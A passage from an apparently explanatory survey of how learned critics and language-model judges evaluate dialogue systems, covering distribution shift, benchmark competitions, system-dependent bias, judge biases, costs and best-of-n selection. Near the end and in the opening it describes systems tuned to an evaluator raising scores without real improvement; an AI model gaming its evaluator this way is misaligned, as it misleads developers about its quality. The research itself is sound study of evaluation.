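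Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later applied to. In this example, the critic had seen replies of both lengths, but the link between length and quality changed. A new system may also write replies unlike any in the training data, for instance with headings and bullet points, so the critic has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on replies from the system trained using it. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) shows that tuning a system to a critic can lead the system to produce replies that the critic misjudges. An untuned system may write some of these replies too.

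*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to watch for changes in the distribution of scores, disagreement between evaluators, and high scores with little independent support. These signs can be ambiguous. The critic in the example would give the new system lower scores than before, but scores would also fall if the new system were worse.

### When the new system resembles the old ones

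Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, trained a critic called AutoJudge that worked almost as well on unseen systems. AutoJudge is similar to ADEM but needs no reference reply. They had each of five dialogue systems talk to a copy of itself, starting from 100 Twitter conversations, and crowdworkers rated the 5,000 resulting replies. AutoJudge's correlation with the ratings was 0.57 when it had trained on all five systems but not on the test conversations, and 0.54 when it had trained on no replies from the system it was scoring.

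As with ADEM, part of the drop may come from testing on one system at a time. But four of the five systems were variations on a single design, so the critic had usually been trained on systems very similar to the unseen one. The result is good evidence that a critic can score a new system when it has been trained on similar ones, but we can't infer much from it about whether AutoJudge could score one of today's assistants.

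Training on more systems may help critics judge unseen ones. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a reward model on AI agents' attempts at multi-step tasks. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On attempts by an unseen language model, AUROC averaged 0.795 after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two. It was about 0.86 for models in the training data. Adding the second model added no new tasks, so the paper attributes the gain to variety among models.

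On benchmarks missing from the training data, however, the reward model did no better than the same network without this training, no matter how many benchmarks it had learned from. These figures do not apply directly to conversation, which lacks such clear successes and failures, but dialogue critics also do best on data similar to their training data.

### The same critics on different ratings

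In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri tested 23 metrics on ten sets of human ratings. The next table gives some of the reply-level rank correlations. GRADE, the only critic in the table not yet introduced, tracks how topics change during a conversation and was trained on DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations about everyday life. The version of USR in this comparison was trained on conversations about interesting facts, MAUDE on conversations between people playing invented characters, and ADEM on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations.

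| Metric | Facts | Invented characters, USR's ratings | Invented characters, GRADE's ratings | Everyday life, GRADE's ratings | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| MAUDE | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Average of all metrics' scores | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

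MAUDE did best on invented characters. ADEM's highest figure was on Twitter, but METEOR, a formula with no training on dialogue, did much better there. Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics did best on the ratings their designers had used to test them. They suggest that familiar training data is only part of the reason, and that designers may also have chosen a method to suit those ratings or adjusted its settings until it agreed with them.

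The subject of the conversations can't explain all the variation. Another set of ratings also covered coherence in DailyDialog conversations, but USR's correlation there was 0.65 instead of 0.06, and GRADE's was 0.70 instead of 0.25. The replies in this easier set came from an older kind of neural network, while those in the harder set came from newer systems. Old systems often make obvious mistakes, which a critic can detect without understanding much. The sets also differ in how much of the conversation comes before each reply, so the difference in systems may not explain the whole gap.

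The type of system also mattered, and a developer who switched types could find that a usable critic had become nearly useless. USR's correlation was 0.42 on replies that systems had retrieved from existing text and 0.15 on replies they had composed. A critic called FlowScore had the opposite pattern, with −0.05 on retrieved replies and 0.22 on composed ones.

The average of all the metrics' scores beat every individual metric on the first two sets in the table, probably because the metrics rely on different cues and some of their errors cancel. Averaging did not help much with GRADE's ratings of everyday conversations, where most of the metrics failed.

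### Competitions with hidden test sets

Researchers who test their own critic can, even unintentionally, keep adjusting it until it does well. The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions, limits this by testing entries on ratings the teams have not seen.

*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes the tenth edition. Nine teams could develop their metrics on 14 public sets of ratings, but the rules barred them from training directly on human scores, because critics trained that way "can easily overfit". The organisers then tested the metrics on five hidden sets, two of which contained new replies from eight systems, ranging from simple recurrent networks to GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020.

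The winning entry combined seven measures and had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the hidden ratings, down from 0.39 on the public ones. The team with the highest correlation on the public sets, 0.52, fell to 0.02 on the hidden sets. Its correlation was 0.76 on one public set of conversations between invented characters but 0.03 on a hidden set from the same source, so unfamiliar subject matter can't have been the main cause. Its metric may have fitted the public ratings too closely, although a mistake in the submitted scores could also explain the drop.

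The eleventh edition tested metrics on conversations with newer systems, including ChatGPT, in English, Chinese and Spanish. Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. The best entry combined several trained models with scores from ChatGPT itself. Its average correlation was 0.49 for single replies and 0.69 for whole conversations. The second figure is too high, because it weights the three languages equally and the Spanish test had only three conversations. Without Spanish, it is 0.62. In a separate test on reworded English conversations, no team beat the organisers' simple metric at scoring whole conversations.

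For the twelfth edition, students talked to six assistants from late 2024 and rated the conversations on ten qualities, such as empathy, trust and curiosity. Teams could use only open language models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and they developed their metrics on conversations with earlier systems. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the organisers' baseline, a small Llama 3 model with a simple prompt, beat both teams. Its correlation with the students' ratings averaged only 0.17, and that average ignores minus signs, so a correlation of −0.10 with ratings of skill counted as 0.10. Its correlation with ratings of overall quality was higher, at 0.38.

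These results don't show that metrics got worse between 2023 and 2025, because the later contest used smaller models and asked about vaguer qualities. It also had only 120 test conversations, so a single correlation could easily be off by 0.18 in either direction. Mendonça and colleagues noticed that every metric favoured the assistant from Mistral, relative to the others, while the students ranked it much lower. They think this is probably why correlations fell so far between the development and test conversations.

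### How favouring one system upsets a ranking

A critic can agree closely with raters on single replies and still rank the worst system first. In the invented example below, the critic matches the raters' scores for systems A and B but scores every reply from system C one point higher than they do.

| System | Raters' scores | Evaluator's scores | Raters' average | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
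| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 4, 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| C | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |

The correlation is 0.91 across the 12 replies and perfect within each system. Yet system C moves from last place to first, and collecting more replies would not correct this.

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, compare such an evaluator to a measuring stick that changes length depending on what it measures. To find out how much it changes, they first pool the replies of all systems and estimate the average human rating that goes with each evaluator score $m$. This gives a conversion function, $f_G(m)$. For system $k$, with $N$ replies, they then calculate the expected deviation:

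$$\text{ED}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_G\big(m_k^{(j)}\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_k^{(j)}$$

The first term is the average rating that the evaluator's scores would lead one to expect, and the second is the average that people actually gave. A positive result means that the evaluator overrates the system. The system dependence is the difference between the largest and smallest deviations:

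$$\text{SysDep} = \max_k \text{ED}(k) - \min_k \text{ED}(k)$$

In the example, four replies have an evaluator score of 3. People gave two of them a 3 and the other two a 2, so $f_G(3)$ is 2.5. Converting every score this way gives deviations of −0.31 for A, −0.25 for B and +0.56 for C. The system dependence is about 0.88, which is more than the 0.75 gap between the best and worst systems' average ratings.

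Von Däniken and colleagues applied this to machine translation, where experts had marked the errors in the output of 15 systems translating from Chinese to English. The experts' scores start at 0 for a perfect translation and fall with each error. XCOMET, the trained metric that agreed best with human ratings in that year's competition, had a correlation of 0.65 with the experts' scores on single passages. But an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst. XCOMET ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th.

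XCOMET's system dependence was 2.8 points, while the best and worst systems were only 4.5 points apart. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers repeatedly split a single system's ratings at random and treated the halves as different systems. The largest system dependence this produced was about 0.7. Other metrics had the same problem. On the same translations, system dependence was 4.2 for BLEU and 1.6 for GEMBA-MQM, a prompted language model. The experiment did not include dialogue, but the Mistral result looks like the same effect.

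### Why whole systems are easier to rank

Correlations are often higher for whole systems than for single replies because averaging removes random errors. Suppose that an evaluator's score is the human score plus two unrelated errors: a constant bias for or against each system, and a random error on each reply. If $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the systems' average human scores, $\sigma_B$ that of the biases and $\sigma_E$ that of the random errors, then with $n$ replies per system the expected system-level correlation is roughly

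$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2/n}}$$

If human scores for single replies have a standard deviation of 1, a critic's random errors have a standard deviation of 2, and its biases for or against each system have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reply-level correlation is only 0.45. The system-level correlation is 0.93 if the systems' average human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each system supplies 1,000 replies. Tripling the standard deviation of the biases to 0.3 lowers the system-level correlation to 0.70 but barely changes the reply-level correlation, which falls to 0.44. A test on single replies can therefore miss these biases, which are the errors that matter most for ranking systems.

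In Yeh and colleagues' comparison, FlowScore's rank correlation with human judgement was 0.14 on single conversations with 20 systems and 0.90 on the systems' averages. Averaging did not help GRADE, whose correlations on the same data were −0.07 and −0.48. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that metrics were more reliable for whole systems than for single sentences, but that their performance depended on the data and the system.

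The reliability of such a result depends heavily on the number of systems. With 20 systems, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.76 to 0.96. FlowScore was also the best of 13 metrics on this data, so its correlation may be partly due to chance. With five systems, the range would be about 0.1 to 0.99. On the five systems in the facts set, 11 of the 23 metrics, including BLEU and METEOR, reached at least 0.90. That is more than chance would produce, but it doesn't show which of the 11 is best.

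### Close rivals

High system-level correlations usually come from mixing good systems with bad ones. If the standard deviation of the system averages in the calculation above were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the correlation would fall from 0.93 to 0.39, with no change in the evaluator's errors. Developers choosing between two good systems face this harder case, because the systems' averages are close together.

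Human ratings can also fail to distinguish systems of similar quality. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied 1,324 pairs of translation systems whose output people had rated from 0 to 100. Researchers would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a one-point difference reliably, even if every judgement matched the average score people would give that translation. The top five Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were less than three points apart.

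Wei and Jia treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but consistent. If one system is truly a point better, 600 judgements of each from the imaginary rater would identify it about 82% of the time. Given enough text, a metric biased toward the weaker system by half a point would still pick the better system every time. With a bias of a point and a half, it would pick the weaker system every time, and its consistency would make the wrong answer look convincing.

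Across all the pairs, BERTScore, which compares word vectors in a translation with those in a reference, was as accurate as 600 ordinary human judgements per system. Even with unlimited text, it would have picked the wrong system in about 9% of pairs. For summaries, the best metric would have been wrong in about 29% of pairs. The low correlations in the DSTC contests suggest that the error rate for dialogue critics may be closer to 29%, but Wei and Jia did not test any dialogue critics.

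A critic's bias should do less harm in a comparison between two versions of the same system, because they tend to write alike and much of the bias cancels. Von Däniken and colleagues' data include two versions of a translation system called NLLB that differ in how they choose words. On Chinese, XCOMET overrated one by 2.0 points and the other by 1.6, so most of the bias was common to both. But the difference in bias, 0.36, was larger than the 0.21 gap in their human scores, and XCOMET ranked them in the wrong order. From English to German, the gap in human scores was 1.25 points, larger than the 0.65 difference in bias, and XCOMET ranked them correctly. In dialogue, the bias is least likely to cancel when the new version changes something the critic relies on, such as the length of its replies.

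## How well do language models prompted as judges match human raters?

Critics are least reliable on systems unlike those in their training data. A judge avoids part of this problem because it is a general language model that doesn't need training on ratings of particular systems. Researchers give it instructions and the conversation, then ask for a verdict. They can measure politeness instead of accuracy by changing only the instructions. Developers do usually train assistants on human preferences, though, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that this is why the models' verdicts tend to resemble people's.

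### From a prompt to a score

The prompt usually contains the criteria, the conversation and the format for the verdict. Some judges compare two replies and name a winner or a tie, while others score a single reply. Scoring requires fewer judgements when there are many systems, but small differences may not show up in the scores, and the scores may shift when researchers switch to another judge. With either method, researchers can include a reference answer and ask the judge for reasons.

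Whole-number scores produce many ties, because most acceptable replies may get a 4 out of 5. Researchers can get finer scores from the probabilities that a language model calculates for each possible next token. If $P(r)$ is the probability of the digit $r$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \, P(r)$$

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the probability-weighted average score is 4.2. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* used this method with a family of open models. The five digits always had a combined probability of at least 0.9997, so ignoring all other tokens made almost no difference.

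Researchers often run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as they do with critics that read two replies together. If a judge gives reply A a 0.9 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, a weak preference for A. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule. They counted a win only if the judge picked the same reply in both orders, and treated every other result as a tie.

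The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker assistants' answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, including on some problems it could solve on its own. Asking it to work out the answer before grading cut the failures to six. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to three.

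### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the system must write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six systems answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

When both raters named a winner on the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. If ties also count as verdicts, agreement falls to 66% and 63%. If the three verdicts are equally common, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the value of about 0.5 that Norman and colleagues found for later judges.

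The six systems also differed a lot in quality, which makes agreement easier. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched pairs of systems and nearly 100% of the time on the most lopsided. A developer choosing between two versions of one assistant should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's judgments to raters who had disagreed with it. The raters called the judgments reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%. They may have overlooked something the first time, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them.

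### Why recent results differ so much

In studies from 2025 and 2026, kappas between language model judges and human raters range from 0.14 to 0.87. The highest comes from *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), which tested voice assistants on 452 recorded conversations. The people who recorded the conversations also wrote checklists for the assistant's final reply, with 1,712 yes-or-no criteria in all, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". Human graders and six language models then marked replies against the checklists.

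*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests assistants that look things up with online tools. A simulated user makes a vague request, answers the assistant's questions and then makes two more requests. A language model judges whether the assistant fully met each request. In separate prompts, it also scores the conversation on five aspects of quality, such as relevance and efficiency.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) had a language model judge and human raters score conversations with coding agents for naturalness and coherence. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) did the same for a students' policy assistant, whose answers had to be correct and grounded in the documents it retrieved.

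Several of these studies used scales with three or five levels, where a near miss is less serious than a large one. Weighted kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

$o_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the rater gave level $i$ and the judge gave level $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ grows with the distance between the levels. With quadratic weights, a difference of four levels counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

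| What the judge decided | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply meets one written criterion | Gosai and colleagues | 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the judge |
| How natural a conversation is | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.70 (quadratic weights) |
| Whether the assistant met a request | Gholami and colleagues | 0.68 |
| How good a conversation is on five aspects | Gholami and colleagues | 0.53 (quadratic weights) |
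| How coherent a conversation is | *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | 0.51 (quadratic weights) |
| Whether an answer rests on the retrieved documents | *Unjamming Deferrals* | 0.40 (linear weights) |
| Whether an answer is correct | *Unjamming Deferrals* | 0.14 (linear weights) |

The top figure is due in large part to the checklists, because people had already decided what mattered in each conversation and broken it into small questions. This left the judge little to interpret. For example, deciding whether a reply mentions leather is much easier than deciding whether a long conversation about code is coherent.

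A judge also needs the right information. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* received the passages that the assistant had retrieved, which are enough to check whether an answer follows from them, but perhaps not whether it is correct. It gave an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from the human raters. Gholami and colleagues' judge received only the tool results for the current request, so it could wrongly fail an assistant that reused results from an earlier request.

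Judges that agreed only moderately with human raters on single conversations often still ranked systems the same way. The *Dialogue SWE-Bench* judge put pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters every time for naturalness and 84.3% of the time for coherence.

Emotional conversations are harder for language models to judge as humans do. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who excused their own bad behaviour and grew more provocative with each turn. GPT-4o and three trained raters scored 70 of the conversations using the same instructions. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the raters' average scores was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for respectful tone, 0.38 for engagement with the user's situation and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

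Deng and colleagues attribute the judge's lower correlation with raters on ethical guidance to lower agreement among people about ethics. Their data don't support that, because the reliability of the raters' average was about the same for ethical guidance (0.69) as for tone (0.68). That reliability would allow a correlation of up to about 0.83, so most of the shortfall must come from the judge, or from the judge and the raters applying different definitions of ethical guidance. With 70 conversations, though, any of these correlations could be off by 0.2.

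*EmplifAI* (She, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model judge gave the strongest system nearly perfect scores, while human raters scored it lower. Several language models wrote Japanese dialogues in which someone comforts a patient with a chronic illness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 dialogues from each model on seven qualities, and crowdworkers scored the dialogues from four of the models. Gemini gave OpenAI's o3-pro between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 on every quality, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.87 to 4.57. The two sets of scores for o3-pro had no significant correlation. For the other three models, the correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.79.

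Scores that are nearly all 5s can't correlate strongly with anyone else's. But the judge and the crowdworkers also ranked the best two systems differently. The crowdworkers found DeepSeek's replies slightly less harmful and more reassuring than o3-pro's, whereas the judge put o3-pro well ahead. She et al. examined the largest disagreements and found that the judge had rewarded polite, constructive advice, while the crowdworkers had wanted replies that acknowledged the patient's distress before trying to fix it.

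By contrast, in *MultiTalk* (2026), a Gemma judge's scores had rank correlations of at least 0.84 with human scores on 100 samples of spoken conversation. The samples came from five systems, and differences between the systems may have raised the correlations, as with ADEM. With a Qwen judge of similar size, the correlations were only 0.73 to 0.77 on the same samples.

### Quality scores and finished tasks

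A judge can agree fairly well with human raters about quality even if its quality scores are only weakly related to whether the assistant met users' requests. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first of nine assistants on Gholami and colleagues' quality rubric but second to last on meeting users' requests, with a score of 56.3%. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh for quality and second for meeting requests. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.23.

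GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls and scored best for efficiency and consistency, two measures that favor an assistant that stops early. Weighting the measures differently would not have solved the problem, because the model also ranked third for correctness, only 0.005 behind the leader. An answer can match everything the tools returned and still not be what the user asked for. In one conversation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests.

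The same language model judged both quality and success, so the difference comes from the questions in the prompt. Each assistant had about 2,600 conversations, so such large differences between these nine assistants are unlikely to be due to chance. But with only nine assistants, a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a general correlation between the two measures of anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

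### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can also test a judge without using human ratings as the standard, by planting a flaw in a conversation and checking whether the judge finds it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of conversations about the same document, with one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. There were seven kinds of flaw, including contradicting an earlier answer, inventing a fact and failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant. To get a pair right, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, so it could rarely succeed by guessing.

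Tang and colleagues ranked 21 judges with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each pair of conversations as an opponent that a judge beats by getting it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points, Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh with 1,510 and gpt-oss-120b second to last with 867. A typical pair in which the assistant should have asked for clarification had 1,525 points. By the formula used for Arena scores, Gemini would get such a pair right 92% of the time, Opus 48% and gpt-oss 2%. Needless refusals were much easier to spot, and gpt-oss would get a typical pair of that kind right 53% of the time.

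The low-ranked gpt-oss-120b is also the judge in *ToolTurns*, where its agreement with human verdicts on task success had a kappa of 0.68. A model that can't find a subtle flaw in a long conversation may still be adequate for a simpler question. The weak judges in *RankJudge* also tended to label every flaw as evasion, so their explanations would be a poor guide for a developer fixing the problem.

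Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts on Opus 4.7, including one with decision rules and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none made it as good a judge as the older Opus 4.6. The scoring format also affected how the judges ranked. When they scored each conversation from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, the ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.81 with the original.

A test that uses planted flaws is reliable only if the flaws were planted correctly. Tang and colleagues checked 120 of the pairs by hand and found 17 ambiguous or faulty, mostly among the hardest, so they removed the hardest 5% from the test. People may also care less about some of these flaws than the researchers do.

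*SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev et al., 2026) tested a judge of maths tutors in a similar way. The tutors followed or broke rules such as not giving away the solution, and the judge classified 84.4% of the cases correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 72% for adapting an explanation to the student to 100% for responding to emotions. The judge was more often too strict than too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the student, the tutor and the judge, which may have made the test easier.

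### Position, length and family

The best-known bias is towards the answer in a particular position, usually the first. In Zheng and colleagues' test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and favoured the first answer in most of the other cases. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict only 24% of the time. Both models are long obsolete, and even people might not have been able to tell some of the answers apart, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the bias in a current judge. Some of Arena's votes show a similar bias in people.

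Running both orders remains the usual remedy, but it doubles the number of judge calls and, under the strict rule, produces many ties between similar replies. Choosing the order at random needs only one call per pair. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) randomised the order in this way before GPT-5 compared replies. The bias then cancels out over many comparisons, although it can still decide any single one.

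Judges also tend to favour long replies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did 9% of the time. More recently, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* also reported a small effect of length. The identity of the system that wrote a summary explained 39.5% of the variance in a judge's scores, and 36.9% after adjusting for the summaries' length.

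Length had a stronger effect in dialogue, but the judges may not cause all of it. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, the share of criteria that a system met rose almost linearly with the length of its replies. The judges and human graders agreed so closely that a person using the same checklist would give much the same marks. A longer reply has more chances to include the required content. The relationship remained even though Gosai and colleagues had included criteria that penalise unwanted content, a common remedy. They read replies from the high-scoring Gemini systems and found no sign that padding explained the scores. Another remedy is to adjust scores statistically for length, as Arena does with votes.

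Researchers also worry that a judge will favour its own family of models. Tang and colleagues repeated their test with conversations written by Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 dropped from second to seventh among the judges, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98). Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model had written both conversations in every pair, so favouring its own writing could not improve a judge's ranking. A better explanation is that a model easily detects the kind of flaw it would itself write.

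The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour systems from their own model family. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not overrate its own replies more than those of other chatbots. In *ToolTurns*, gpt-oss gave itself the lowest success rate of the nine assistants, partly because it often failed to mark its answers as final. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna favoured the systems of a rival company. A judge may therefore be biased towards some family, but nobody can predict which one from the judge's name.

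The simplest precaution is to keep the models under test out of the judging, as Gosai and colleagues did. Researchers can also repeat the scoring with a judge from another company or combine several judges. Deng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 as a second judge, and it ranked their five chatbots in the same order as GPT-4o had. None of these precautions is enough if a developer tunes a system to score well with the judge.

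### When raters disagree or are wrong

Several studies report that a judge agrees with people more than people agree with one another. This can happen because the judge is more consistent than an individual rater, even if it is no better at assessing quality. Suppose that on every yes-or-no question 90% of people would give the same answer. Two random people then agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, while a judge that always gives the most common answer agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

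The gap widens when researchers compare the judge with the majority of a panel. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five experts in 89.3% of 140 cases from spoken conversations, while the experts matched one another 77% to 88% of the time. In the example above, a sixth person would match the majority of the other five about 89% of the time, so Opus 5 did about as well as one ordinary expert. That is still impressive, because Opus 5 had only the text while the experts listened to the audio.

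*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) raises the same objection for judges of code summaries. When raters disagree about an item, comparing a judge with their pooled labels often makes the judge seem to match or surpass people. A fairer test separates these items from those on which raters agree, and compares both the judge and individual people with the same pooled labels.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* compared one judge with two panels that rated summaries, three experts and five crowdworkers, and the panels hardly agreed with each other. The judge's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers, depending on the quality being rated. Using a model 64 times as large raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation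 with the crowdworkers near zero.

The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, while the crowd workers' ratings varied with the news article instead. The experts' ratings are therefore more useful for ranking systems, but the experts had seen one another's first scores before settling on their final ones, so they may have agreed partly because they persuaded one another. Because the two groups rated differently, a claim that a judge agrees with humans is incomplete without identifying the raters.

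When raters make mistakes, a more accurate judge can agree with them less often than a less accurate one. Suppose that raters are right about 80% of factual claims. A judge that is right about 95%, with unrelated mistakes, will agree with them only 77% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05$). A judge that copies all their mistakes will agree with them 100% of the time but be right about only 80% of claims. This worry is realistic, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors when the writing is assertive. To evaluate judges on factual questions, researchers need answers that someone has checked.

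### What a verdict costs

Tang and colleagues paid $0.0023 per comparison for Gemma 4 31B, which ranked sixth of their 21 judges, and more than ten times as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table compares what these two models and human raters would cost for the 785 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate, using the human costs calculated earlier.

| Who compares | One comparison | 785 comparisons |
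|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.0023 | $1.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | over $0.023 | over $18 |
| Crowdworker reading finished conversations | $0.30 | $240 |
| Crowdworker chatting with both systems | $4 | $3,140 |
| Lawyer in Yang and colleagues' study | $15.80 | $12,400 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the costs in the first two rows, but Gemma is still more than 60 times cheaper than the cheapest human option. Paying for more text did not reliably produce better judgements. Opus 4.7 wrote about 550 tokens per comparison, while many judges ranked similarly or lower wrote 7,000 to 10,000.

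At these prices a team can afford to judge every new version of its system, but more verdicts do not remove the judge's biases. Checking the judge against human ratings costs more. She and colleagues paid each crowdworker ¥500 to rate ten dialogues, and without those ratings no one would have questioned o3-pro's near-perfect scores. Researchers can also use a small set of human ratings to correct a judge's average, but they need new ratings when they change the judge, the criteria or the kind of system they are testing.

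## What happens when a system is tuned to please its evaluator?

Learned evaluators are so cheap that developers use them for more than measurement. A developer can have a system write several replies and show the user only the highest-scoring one, or train the system to write higher-scoring replies. Kannan and Vinyals predicted that tuning a system to an evaluator would raise its scores without improving its conversations. Later experiments support this prediction for heavy tuning, which can ruin a system, but light tuning usually improves the replies.

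### Choosing the highest-scoring reply

In best-of-n sampling, the system writes $n$ replies to a message and the evaluator picks one. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow a normal curve and that their correlation is 0.43, like ADEM's with human ratings. On average, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, as it was for ten versions of a system on a leaderboard. The expected gain in quality, also in standard deviations, is only

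$$0.43 \times 1.54 \approx 0.66$$

A reply can come first because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and the winner is usually a bit of both.

| Replies to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.39 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that if a score is the sum of true quality and unrelated noise, both normally distributed, quality always rises with the score. In that case, a developer who read the score as quality could expect more than twice the real gain, but users would still get better replies.

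This calculation requires the correlation among replies to the same message, which can be much lower than the overall correlation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 messages from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same message. Some messages got good replies from every system and others got poor ones, and GPT-5's scores reflected these differences better than the differences between replies to the same message. It chose the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its choices captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. If scores are normally distributed, this share equals the correlation, so the calculation would have predicted 27%.

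GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of replies tied. In a separate test with two replies per message, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the replies directly. Ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The 61% is higher than a developer should expect because the test included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful reply.

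Deriu and Cieliebak used AutoJudge, their critic for Twitter conversations, to choose each reply from those of five systems. Crowdworkers gave the resulting conversations an average of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the best of the five systems and 2.02 for the worst. With 100 conversations per system, a difference of 0.16 could easily be due to chance. But the average for the five systems was about 2.7, so AutoJudge was choosing better than at random.

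### Critics as targets

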